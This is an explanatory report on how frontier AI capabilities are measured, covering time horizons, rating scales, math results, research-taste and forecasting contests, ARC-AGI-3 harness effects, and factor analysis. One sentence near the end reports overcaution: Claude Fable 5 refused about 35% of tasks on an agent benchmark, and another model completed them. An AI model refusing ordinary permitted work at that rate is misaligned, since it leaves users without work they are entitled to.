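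The time horizons of the strongest models are very uncertain. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By May 2026, METR was warning that its existing tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which is why the newer task set matters.

METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, the doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, as it may have done, because they would finish sooner and make those tasks look shorter than they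 should.

### Requiring 80% reliability

A 50% success rate is convenient for statistics, but most employers would want a higher one. METR's curve gives the probability of success on a task of length *t* as 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*), where *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the probability to 80% gives a horizon of *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). If *β* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of *h*, and if *β* is smaller, it is shorter still.

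tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. These imply a *β* of about 0.8, and a success rate of about 26% on eight-hour tasks. For Claude Opus 4.6 the drop was steeper, from about 12 hours to a little over one. If the best models of November 2026 had curves like GPT-5's, their 27 hours would shrink to about five. With a curve like that of Opus 4.6, the figure would be under three.

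The 50% success rate at a model's time horizon is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knows which tasks the model always completes can rely on it for much longer work than its 80% horizon suggests.

The shape of the fitted curve can also lower a model's estimated horizon when the model does better on easy tasks. According to METR, if Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes, its estimated 50% horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9. Its occasional failures on very easy tasks made the fitted curve shallower, so the curve dropped to 50% at a longer task length. Passing those tasks would also have almost doubled the 80% horizon to over two hours, which seems much more sensible for a model that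 has become more reliable.

METR tested other curves and found that predictions for unseen tasks were best when every model had the same slope. If models do share a slope, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, and it can't show that one model is more reliable than another with the same 50% horizon. Users could still use the 80% horizon to roughly estimate how long a task they can delegate.

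Horizons may be far shorter in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google with 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's results. The extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's for matching models. Some gap is expected because METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks. The size of this gap is doubtful, however, because Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from Epoch's combined index instead of using METR measurements of the same models. Some tasks inside a company may also be impossible as stated, and if more than a fifth were, no system could reach 80% success at any task length.

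### Can one model be "twice as capable"?

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that none of the usual measures can show how much more capable one model is than another. The argument depends on the difference between ordinal, interval and ratio scales. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, equal steps represent equal differences, so the rise from 1°C to 2°C is the same as the rise from 2°C to 3°C. A ratio scale also has a true zero, which multiplication requires. Doubling a temperature makes sense on the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, but 2°C isn't twice as hot as 1°C.

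Marks on a mathematics test are a ratio measure of the number of correct answers and, at best, an ordinal measure of mathematical ability. A student with six correct answers has 50% more marks than one with four, but it would be absurd to conclude that the first student is 50% better at mathematics.

Time horizons have the same problem in a less obvious form. Cotra gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about five hours and Opus 4.6 a horizon of 12. If capability grew in proportion to hours, the step between these two models, released two and a half months apart, would be larger than all the progress that led to Opus 4.5. If each doubling counted equally, the same step would be about 1.3 doublings, while going from one minute to five hours would be more than eight. The measurements don't show whether equal gains in capability correspond to equal numbers of hours or equal numbers of doublings.

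There is also evidence against treating doublings as equal. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

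On ADeLe's scale, the step from level 1 to level 2 isn't necessarily equal to the step from 4 to 5, and an ability of 4 isn't necessarily twice an ability of 2. Zhou and colleagues call the scale absolute, and a model's score doesn't depend on how other models perform, but that doesn't make the levels evenly spaced. Percentiles are ranks, so they have the same problem. A few extra marks might move a system from the 50th percentile to the 60th, while a much larger improvement might be needed to get from the 99th to the top.

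Odds of success are perhaps the best candidate for a ratio scale. A model that gets half the items right has odds of 1 to 1, and a model that gets a third right has odds of 1 to 2, so the first has twice the odds. But the odds only measure success on those items. The best chess programs never lose to people, so on this scale they would be infinitely better at chess than people, a description few players would accept.

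Lewis is right that "twice as capable" has no clear meaning when the capability is general. Multiples can still make sense in more specific claims. If a company has 100 two-hour jobs a week and a new model completes 80 of them where the old one completed 40, the new model does twice as many. The company cares about completed jobs, so it doesn't need a unit of intelligence. Similarly, the fall in METR's doubling time from seven months to 3.6 concerns human working time on certain technical tasks, and it doesn't show that intelligence is growing twice as fast.

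Lewis's objection also does not affect judgments about whether a system performs better or worse than a person. To test the claim that a system matches the median worker on at least 90 of 100 kinds of task, an evaluator only has to count the kinds on which the system does at least as well as that worker. The count does not measure the size of any lead, so a narrow win at bookkeeping and an enormous one at mathematics each add one to the total.

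## Measuring narrow skill beyond the best humans

Peak ability needs its own tests because the usual methods fail beyond the level of the best people. Experts can't write an answer key for questions they can't answer, the best human score no longer marks the top of the scale, and METR can't time people on a task nobody can finish. Evaluators can instead have systems compete with one another or with experts, compare their predictions with real-world observations, or set open problems whose solutions a computer can check.

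### Ratings from head-to-head play

The rules of a game determine who won, so the judge doesn't have to understand the moves. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players of the time, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to some professional commentators, and a panel of experts grading each move might well have marked it down, but AlphaGo went on to win the game.

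Elo ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, turn game results into numbers. A player with rating *A* who meets a player with rating *B* has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400)) per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Suppose a program rated 3,000 plays ten games against a person rated 2,800. Its expected score is 0.76 per game, or 7.6 in total. If it scores 9, it exceeds that total by 1.4 points. The rating system multiplies the difference by a constant, often 10 for leading players, so the program's rating rises to 3,014 and the person's falls to 2,786.

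The formula uses only the difference between two ratings. Adding 1,000 to every rating would leave every prediction the same, so the scale has no true zero and no mark for perfect play. The top-rated program might be almost perfect, or a perfect player might beat it 99 times in 100, which would put perfect play about 800 points higher. The game records would look the same in both cases. Checkers is an exception, because Jonathan Schaeffer's team proved in 2007 that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, so every loss means the loser made a mistake.

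Measuring a player's rating also requires opponents who sometimes win. Around the start of 2017, an improved AlphaGo won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. This is good evidence that it led them by at least 500 rating points, but a lead of 5,000 would fit the result just as well. To measure larger leads, DeepMind had to use games between programs. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) gives the version that beat Lee Sedol a rating of 3,739. AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing itself, got 5,185 and beat that version 100–0.

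A rating depends on which opponents a player has met. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any person. Their program didn't play Go well, but it won over 97% of its games against KataGo by provoking blunders, and human experts could copy its strategy. KataGo's high rating accurately summarized its results against ordinary opponents but predicted its results against this program very poorly. Elo ratings also can't represent a situation in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A.

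### Comparing predictions with nature

An experiment can supply an answer that no expert could have worked out. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into shapes, and biologists spent decades trying to predict the shape from the chain. Since 1994, a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has tested prediction methods every two years. The organizers collect chains whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published, or will soon measure. Teams submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the measurements.

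CASP's main score is the average of the percentages of a protein's amino acids that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their measured positions. A prediction that places 60%, 80%, 95% and 100% of them within those distances scores about 84. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4. John Moult, who co-founded the contest, regarded a score of around 90 as roughly comparable to an experimental result.

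Unlike an Elo rating, this scale has a fixed top, but that top is set by laboratory measurements, which have errors. Laboratories often have to crystallize a protein to measure it, which can slightly change its shape. Once predictions are about as accurate as the experiments, a mismatch may come from an experimental error, and the test is saturated. The contest also covers only proteins that laboratories manage to measure. A high score for predicting a protein's shape doesn't show that a system can predict how the protein moves or which drugs will bind to it.

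### Open problems with checkable solutions

Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. A computer can check any proof written in Lean, a formal language for mathematics. People still have to confirm that the Lean statement expresses the original problem, because a valid proof of the wrong statement would also pass.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model, announcing them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026), and the papers solved or made progress on 372. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from one prompt to one AI agent.

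Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that about 63% of the 372 results were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. Only 21% were counterexamples, so the model mostly did something other than search for them. One paper proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros in a region that mathematicians had never been able to rule out. Its Lean statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the function, which makes it easy to compare with the original problem.

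About 42% of the results came with complete Lean proofs. The others are weaker as measurements until somebody checks them. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues describe as a normal amount of repair for new mathematics.

### Counting the failures

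The 372 successes alone could come from a model that solves nearly every problem or one that almost always fails, so calculating a success rate also requires the number of problems attempted. The model solved or made progress on about 9% of the problems, and fully solved about 6%. Someone who gave it another problem of the same kind could reasonably expect similar odds.

Failed attempts also add to the cost. In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems whose main result had seen no progress for at least a decade, at under $2,000 each. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. A commenter on Understanding AI guessed that the success rate was at most 1–5%. The table shows what ten solutions would cost at various success rates if every attempt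 cost the full $2,000.

| Problems attempted | Success rate | Total cost | Cost per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| 200 | 5% | $400,000 | $40,000 |
| 1,000 | 1% | $2 million | $200,000 |

A success rate still depends on which problems the company chose. Leech and colleagues contrast the October rate with a 45% rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement, but the drop is weak evidence about the model unless the two sets of problems were equally hard. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Henry Wilton complains that OpenAI did not explain how it selected the problems or give its failure rates. The total of 4,000 partly resolves the second complaint, but it doesn't show whether the failures were spread evenly or concentrated in a few fields, which an evaluator would need to know to draw a capability profile.

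One solution is for outsiders to choose the problems in advance. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a benchmark of open problems that mathematicians helped sort into tiers of significance. It calls earlier AI discoveries an "existence proof", meaning that they show AI can make important contributions, but not how often it does. According to the Understanding AI comment, AI had solved 3 of the 50 problems, mostly less interesting ones.

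*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. In the six months to early December 2026, 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems were solved, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Because the ranking comes from the mathematical literature, no company could improve the count by choosing easy problems. But the count combines the work of several companies, many models and some people, so it measures the pace of mathematics and doesn't give a success rate for any one system.

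Binder's ranking also addresses a flaw in simple counts of solved problems, which give an obscure puzzle the same weight as the Riemann hypothesis. Counts can also give the wrong date for a solution. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that the website tracking Paul Erdős's problems marked 111 as solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, though people had solved some of them years before.

Comparing the model's 372 successes with a human score of zero would be unfair, because the list contained only problems that nobody had solved. A fair comparison would give people and models the same new problems, starting on the same day with the same budget. Failures are hard to interpret too, since a problem that a model fails to solve may be beyond any known technique. The supply of suitable problems is also limited. Tao (2026) notes that anyone can invent an open problem, such as finding a very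 distant digit of pi, but that few are worth solving.

### Contests against experts

Much valuable work produces a result that evaluators can score, even though it has no single correct answer and no rules for deciding a winner. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) held a contest scored this way in AI research. It defines research taste as the ability to choose interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and tests the last two. The benchmark has eight tasks, in areas such as selecting training data and defending models against hostile prompts.

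The contestant, a person or a model, describes an experiment in words. A coding agent writes the code, runs it on a single Nvidia H100 chip and reports the results. The agent is always Claude Opus 4.8, so better programmers gain little advantage. The contestant then designs the next experiment, and so on until 40 hours of chip time are used or five days have passed.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and paid them to read up on the field first. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. If that attempt took 40 hours to reach its final score and a model reached the same score in 20, the model's "compute multiplier" is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average, 2.3, which is like matching the expert's 40-hour result in about 17 hours.

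The 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the lead is fairly certain, but its size is uncertain. The comparison favours people in one respect, because it sets their best attempt against the model's average over six runs. But the best of about three human attempts may be far below what the world's best researcher would achieve.

The choice of measure also changes how fast models seem to be improving. The compute multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores relative to the expert's have doubled only every 14.6 months. A model can become much faster at matching an expert's result without its final score greatly exceeding the expert's.

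Forecasting contests can compare AI systems with experts on questions whose answers nobody can have seen, because the events haven't happened yet. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a regular Cup open to people and AI systems. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in spring 2026, a bot based on Claude 4.5 Sonnet ranked 33rd against 1,130 people, in the top 3%. It also ranked 33rd against the 54 people who had forecast more than three quarters of the questions, which is below the middle. In September, an AI system won the Cup for the first time and another came second, according to Agence France-Presse's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

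Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In spring 2025, the professionals led by about 20 points. On questions from May to August 2026, they led by 0.26 points per question, which Wilson (2026) treats as a statistical tie in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a similar result on a separate benchmark, which compares models with people who have exceptional forecasting records.

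The Cup victory and the tie are compatible. The Cup ranks individual entrants, and the more bots compete, the more likely it is that one will do well by luck. Combining ten professionals' forecasts cancels out some of their individual errors, so the team is harder to beat than most of its members. The team comparison better shows whether AI has overtaken the best human forecasters, and by that measure it had only matched them.

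### A low point from the same months

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The benchmark kept only judgements they were strongly confident about. On the resulting 92 pairs, an expert would agree with the recorded choice an estimated 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

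Claude Fable 5 got 60%, which is barely distinguishable from guessing because the margin of error with only 92 pairs is about ten points either way. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Wang, 2026) reports a November rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

TASTE depends on a human answer key, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. That might explain a score slightly below the experts' 77%, but it can hardly explain one near 50% unless the researchers' preferences are almost unrelated to the proposals' quality.

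TASTE and TasteVal both concern research judgement, yet models lead the experts on TasteVal and do little better than guess on TASTE. A likely reason is that TasteVal contestants see a score after each experiment and can correct a bad idea, whereas TASTE requires a verdict on work that nobody has done. Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of this explanation by hiding the scoring rule and the scores on four tasks, and Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. The experts had also been able to see the scoring rule and their scores, so 0.54 probably understates how the model would compare with them under equal conditions.

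*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar split in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. A strong result in designing studies is therefore weak evidence that a system can choose good questions.

Training on one ability may also do little for the others. A comment in the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE* argues that if improvement on one hard-to-check benchmark carried over well to others, models would probably be much stronger overall by now. This argument is based on experience rather than an experiment, but it fits these results. An evaluator who finds that a model excels at one skill should test neighbouring skills directly before claiming that the model has those too.

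### The meaning of "superhuman"

People use "superhuman" to mean different things. One Useful Thing applied it to systems that beat most humans, or even most experts, while *Levels of AGI* reserves it for systems that beat every human. By the looser standard, the bot that came 33rd in the Metaculus Cup was superhuman compared with everyone who entered, but not compared with the people who forecast regularly.

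The task needs to be just as specific. Binder calls AI superhuman "at finding solutions to open mathematical problems", which is much narrower than "superhuman at mathematics". Mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures should be, as Nicholas Williams notes in the Proofs and Prompts collection. Similarly, "superhuman at AI research" would be a poor description of Claude Opus 5.5's result. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so this shows that the contest didn't measure radical invention, but it isn't evidence that people did better on these tasks.

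Accounting for cost can change whether a model or a person comes out ahead. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on an early version of the ARC puzzles, at roughly $3,000 per puzzle. A person could solve one for about $5, so hiring people made more economic sense despite o3's impressive accuracy. On TasteVal, the model was cheaper. An average run by Opus 5.5 cost $282, including chip time, against $9,123 for an expert. For the price of one expert attempt, a laboratory could run the model 32 times and keep the best result, which would probably widen its lead over experts, since the benchmark measures that lead using single runs.

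## Fixing the test conditions

Claude Opus 5.5 beat the experts on TasteVal with 40 hours of chip time and another model writing its code. With less chip time or a weaker coding agent, its lead might have been smaller. Every score describes a model under specific test conditions. The main conditions are the harness, the tools the model can use, its reasoning effort (a setting that controls how much it reasons before answering) and its budget of money, time or moves.

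The conditions can matter enormously. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with one harness and 99.9% with another.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is part of a series of tests that Chollet started to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. The test consists of simple computer games that the player has never seen before. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit Chollet co-founded, launched it in March 2026 and describes its design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

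On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and makes one move by pressing one of a few keys or clicking a cell. Nothing happens between moves, so fast reflexes don't help. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The first level is easy and serves as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, which limits the advantage of general knowledge. The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration. It tests commercial models on another 55, which it calls semi-private because the games have to pass through the companies' servers, and keeps 55 more for a competition.

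To check that people could solve the games, the foundation brought 486 members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco. They received at least $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level at the first attempt. The foundation sent games that failed this check back to their designers. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is true because of how it selected them, and doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all.

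A model's score depends on how many moves it takes. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of moves among people who finished it. To score a level, the foundation divides the baseline by the model's number of moves and squares the result. If the baseline is 10, a model that takes 20 moves gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels carry more weight, so in a five-level game the first level counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15.

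Suppose a model matches the baseline on the first three levels of such a game, takes twice as many moves on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or about 47%. The overall score is the average across games. A cap limits the credit for beating the baseline, so a score of 100% means roughly matching the middle finisher, and better play is possible. OpenAI later estimated that the average human tester would score only 48% on the public games.

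The launch rules also stop a model once it has used five times the human number of moves on a level. The levels come in order, so a model that needs six times as many moves as a human to understand the second level never reaches the later ones, which carry most of the credit. The foundation considers the effect of the cutoff negligible because a level finished that slowly would earn at most 4% anyway, but this counts only the credit lost on that level.

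### One model, eight scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on the semi-private games under two harnesses. The standard harness is minimal and works the same way for every company's models. The "provider adapter" uses the company's own features for managing a long conversation.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |
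| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% for $37,317 | 98.4% for $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |

The two famous scores come from different effort levels as well as different harnesses. When effort was the same, the adapter added 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. Going from medium to maximum effort added 24 points with the standard harness but almost nothing with the adapter, where Astra was already close to the ceiling. An evaluator who used only the adapter might have concluded that effort hardly matters in these games. The small differences within the adapter column probably mean little, because ARC Prize uses a single run for each score.

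More reasoning usually costs more, but here the total cost fell as effort rose because Astra needed fewer moves to finish. The effort level is therefore a poor substitute for the actual cost in a report, and so is an official spending limit. ARC Prize's testing policy caps each run on the semi-private games at $10,000, but every run in the table cost more.

### What the second harness kept

A language model keeps no memory between requests, so the harness has to resend the earlier conversation before each move, and the model can't use anything the harness leaves out. Models like Astra produce both private reasoning and a visible reply. The standard harness resends the replies, including any notes the model wrote in them, but discards the private reasoning after every move.

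Suppose a model concludes that touching the blue square opens the door on the right, then replies with only the word "up". If only that reply is sent back on the next turn, the conversation shows the move but not the reason for it, so the model has to work out the reason again. The adapter also sends back the private reasoning, in a form that the tester can pass on but can't read. When the conversation gets too long, the adapter replaces older parts with a summary, which is called compaction.

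OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained the problem in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the official test. OpenAI found that the official harness was discarding the model's reasoning and deleting the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. One picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so that limit leaves room for at most about 42 pictures. People need about 50 moves for one level of the public game vc33, so the harness could delete the start of the level before a model reached the end.

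OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction and tested Sol on the 25 public games. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level, Sol finished all six levels. OpenAI benefits from a high score, but neither setting gives Sol any information about the games, and ARC Prize's own results for Astra later showed the same pattern.

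How much each setting contributed is less clear, since OpenAI gives only their combined effect. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, notes that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". A model that does little private reasoning has little of it to retain, so much of the gain may come from compaction or from working that Astra wrote in its visible replies.

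Constantin rightly objects to comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because Astra was tested with the adapter and Sol with the standard harness. But the article's title is overstated, because most of the improvement came from the model. When both models used the standard harness, the score still rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is 55 of the 92 points between the original scores.

### The models of November 2026

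ARC Prize's *Results* page gives ARC-AGI-3 scores of 100.00% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. It lists one score per model and doesn't name the harness. These three are probably adapter scores, because the page's score for GPT-6, 99.95%, matches Astra's best adapter result. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) confirms this for GPT-6.2 Astra.

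Other reports give much lower figures because they use the standard harness. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's standard result for GPT-6.2 Astra as 70.3% in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), and gives 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, from the same month.

Anthropic's model leads by nine points with the standard harness, and OpenAI's leads by two on the results page, so either company could truthfully claim the better score. The nine-point lead is more informative, because both models are close to the ceiling on the results page and each score comes from one run. But that lead shows only which model plays better when it has to rely on its own notes, and few customers would use either model that way.

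### Testing a model or a system

ARC Prize originally argued for a common harness so that the official score would measure the model's intelligence and not the ingenuity of people who prepared software for the test. Early experiments supported this. Researchers at Duke University built a harness while working with three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of another game, but on a different game, BP35, the model scored 0% with or without it. A harness like that can greatly improve results on one game without helping on the next. If every model uses the same simple harness, nobody can gain an advantage this way.

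However, the same harness can handicap some models more than others. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so removing that reasoning tests them in a situation they weren't trained for. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a related dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI interface that lacked features Anthropic's already offered.

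Chollet replied that testers should not use a harness built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that every customer can use, even if they differ between companies, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. Retained reasoning is clearly allowed under this rule. The human players could also remember their thinking from one move to the next, so the adapter arguably makes the comparison with people fairer.

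Google DeepMind prefers to test whole systems, partly because those are what people use. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* adds that companies often don't disclose how their products work, so testers may be unable to separate a model from the software around it. It also points out that the human brain, like these systems, consists of connected parts with different functions.

DeepMind concedes that this makes a model's measured intelligence depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. The objection is serious for tools that supply a missing ability, such as a calculator or a search engine. It is weaker for retained reasoning, which gives the model only what it had already worked out.

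ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result because they measure different things. The adapted score and its cost are useful to someone choosing a product, while the standard score is more useful to a researcher studying how models perform with minimal help. Even then, the kind of minimal help provided may suit some models better than others.

### Changing one condition at a time

The Decoder's July comparison put Sol, at 38.3%, ahead of Claude Opus 5, at 30.2%. OpenAI tested Sol on the public games, at maximum effort and with its own settings. ARC Prize tested Opus 5 on the semi-private games with the official harness. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that it used only high effort because it had little time for testing. The games, effort and harness all differed, so the two scores can't show which model was better. Correcting for the different games would also be hard, because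 ARC Prize's launch report describes the public set as easier than the private games, while its current policy describes it as harder than the semi-private set.

To compare two models, an evaluator should give both the same games and budget, and ideally test each with both harnesses. Each company defines its own effort labels, and "high" may mean far more computation at one than at another, so it is better to test several levels and plot the scores against cost, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* does. ARC Prize calculates cost from retail prices, which can fall without any change in the model, so a report should also give the date.

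Budgets differ most between the leaderboard and the foundation's public competition. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) lists the competition's limits as nine hours on one graphics chip with no internet connection. Tufa Labs won in December with 72.56%, according to Faisal, slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's standard score. That is impressive on so little hardware, but Tufa Labs entered a system built for this contest and played different games from Astra, so the score is weak evidence that its system is as generally capable.

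### What a report should state

A reader should be able to tell from the report exactly what the evaluators tested. The right-hand column gives the details for Astra's 99.9%.

| Condition | What to state | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, and any other model that contributed | GPT-6 Astra |
| Tasks | Which set, and whether developers could have seen it | Semi-private games |
| Harness | Instructions, and what the model keeps between requests | Provider adapter, with retained reasoning and compaction |
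| Tools | Everything the model could use | None added, under ARC Prize's default policy |
| Effort | The setting, and the other settings tried | High, the best of several |
| Budget | Limits, and the amount actually spent | $18,817 |
| Attempts | Number of runs, and how the evaluator combined them | One run |
| Tester | Who ran the test | ARC Prize |

When evaluators combine many results into a capability profile, all the results should come from one model version, tested under conditions the evaluators chose before seeing the scores. Suppose one model matches the median professional on 60 of 100 kinds of task and a second model also matches on 60, with 30 in common. Together they cover 90, enough to meet a claim that requires 90, but each model covers only 60. A list that combined the theorems of OpenAI's unreleased model with Claude Fable 5.2's freelance projects and GPT-6.2 Astra's game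 scores would describe a system that nobody has tested. Choosing the best harness for each task after seeing the results creates the same problem with a single model.

Some products pass work between models automatically, and evaluators can reasonably test the combination as one system if they say so. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 with Anthropic's default setting, which sends requests flagged as unsafe to one of two other Claude models. Those models produced about 4% of the output. The share can be much larger. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 took over. The evaluators compared Fable 5 with its rivals separately on the tasks it had done alone and on those where Opus had helped.

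## Testing whether one general score is justified

An evaluator who has tested a system in ten domains has ten scores, but most readers will want one. Before combining the scores, the evaluator can check whether they are correlated across many systems. If models that are better at mathematics are also better at law and planning, one number can convey most of the differences between them. Otherwise, two models with the same total may have very different strengths.

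### From a table of scores to a first component

The usual check is principal component analysis, which starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The evaluator puts the columns on a common scale by subtracting each column's average and dividing by its standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. A hard test with scores from 5% to 20% then counts as much as an easier one with scores from 40% to 95%.

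The next step is to calculate the correlation between every pair of columns. A correlation of 1 means two tests separate the models in the same way, and 0 means the scores on one do not help predict the scores on the other. The analysis then finds the weights, one per benchmark, that make the models' weighted totals vary as much as possible. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always increase the variation. This weighted total is the first component. The second is the weighted total that captures the most remaining variation while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

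If *K* benchmarks all correlate at the same positive value *r*, the first component explains a share of (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)/*K* of the variation. For five benchmarks, the share is 60% if *r* is 0.5 and 90% if *r* is 0.875. Even if the benchmarks are unrelated, the share is 20% for five and about 8% for twelve, so a share from four or five benchmarks isn't directly comparable with one from twelve.

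Small samples can also produce large components by chance. To check for this, parallel analysis shuffles each column of scores separately, so that the scores no longer match the right models, and recalculates the components. It repeats this thousands of times. The evaluator keeps a component only if it is larger than nearly all of its counterparts from the shuffled data.

Factor analysis tries to explain the same correlations with the hypothesis that each model has some amount of an unobserved factor *g*, and that its standardized score on test *j* is *λⱼg* + *eⱼ*. The loading *λⱼ* is how strongly the test depends on the factor, and *eⱼ* covers everything specific to that test, including luck. Two tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should then correlate at 0.72. If they correlate at 0.95 instead, they share something besides *g*, and one factor isn't enough.

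A general factor usually explains less of the variance in test scores than the first principal component does, because it leaves out the variance specific to each test. If five tests all correlate with one another at 0.5, the first component explains 60% of the variance and the general factor explains 50%. People comparing studies often overlook this difference.

### Spearman's general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests have little obvious in common. He proposed that a single general factor, *g*, explained this. Later research has repeatedly confirmed the pattern. People's scores on different tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, and the general factor typically accounts for 40–50% of the variation.

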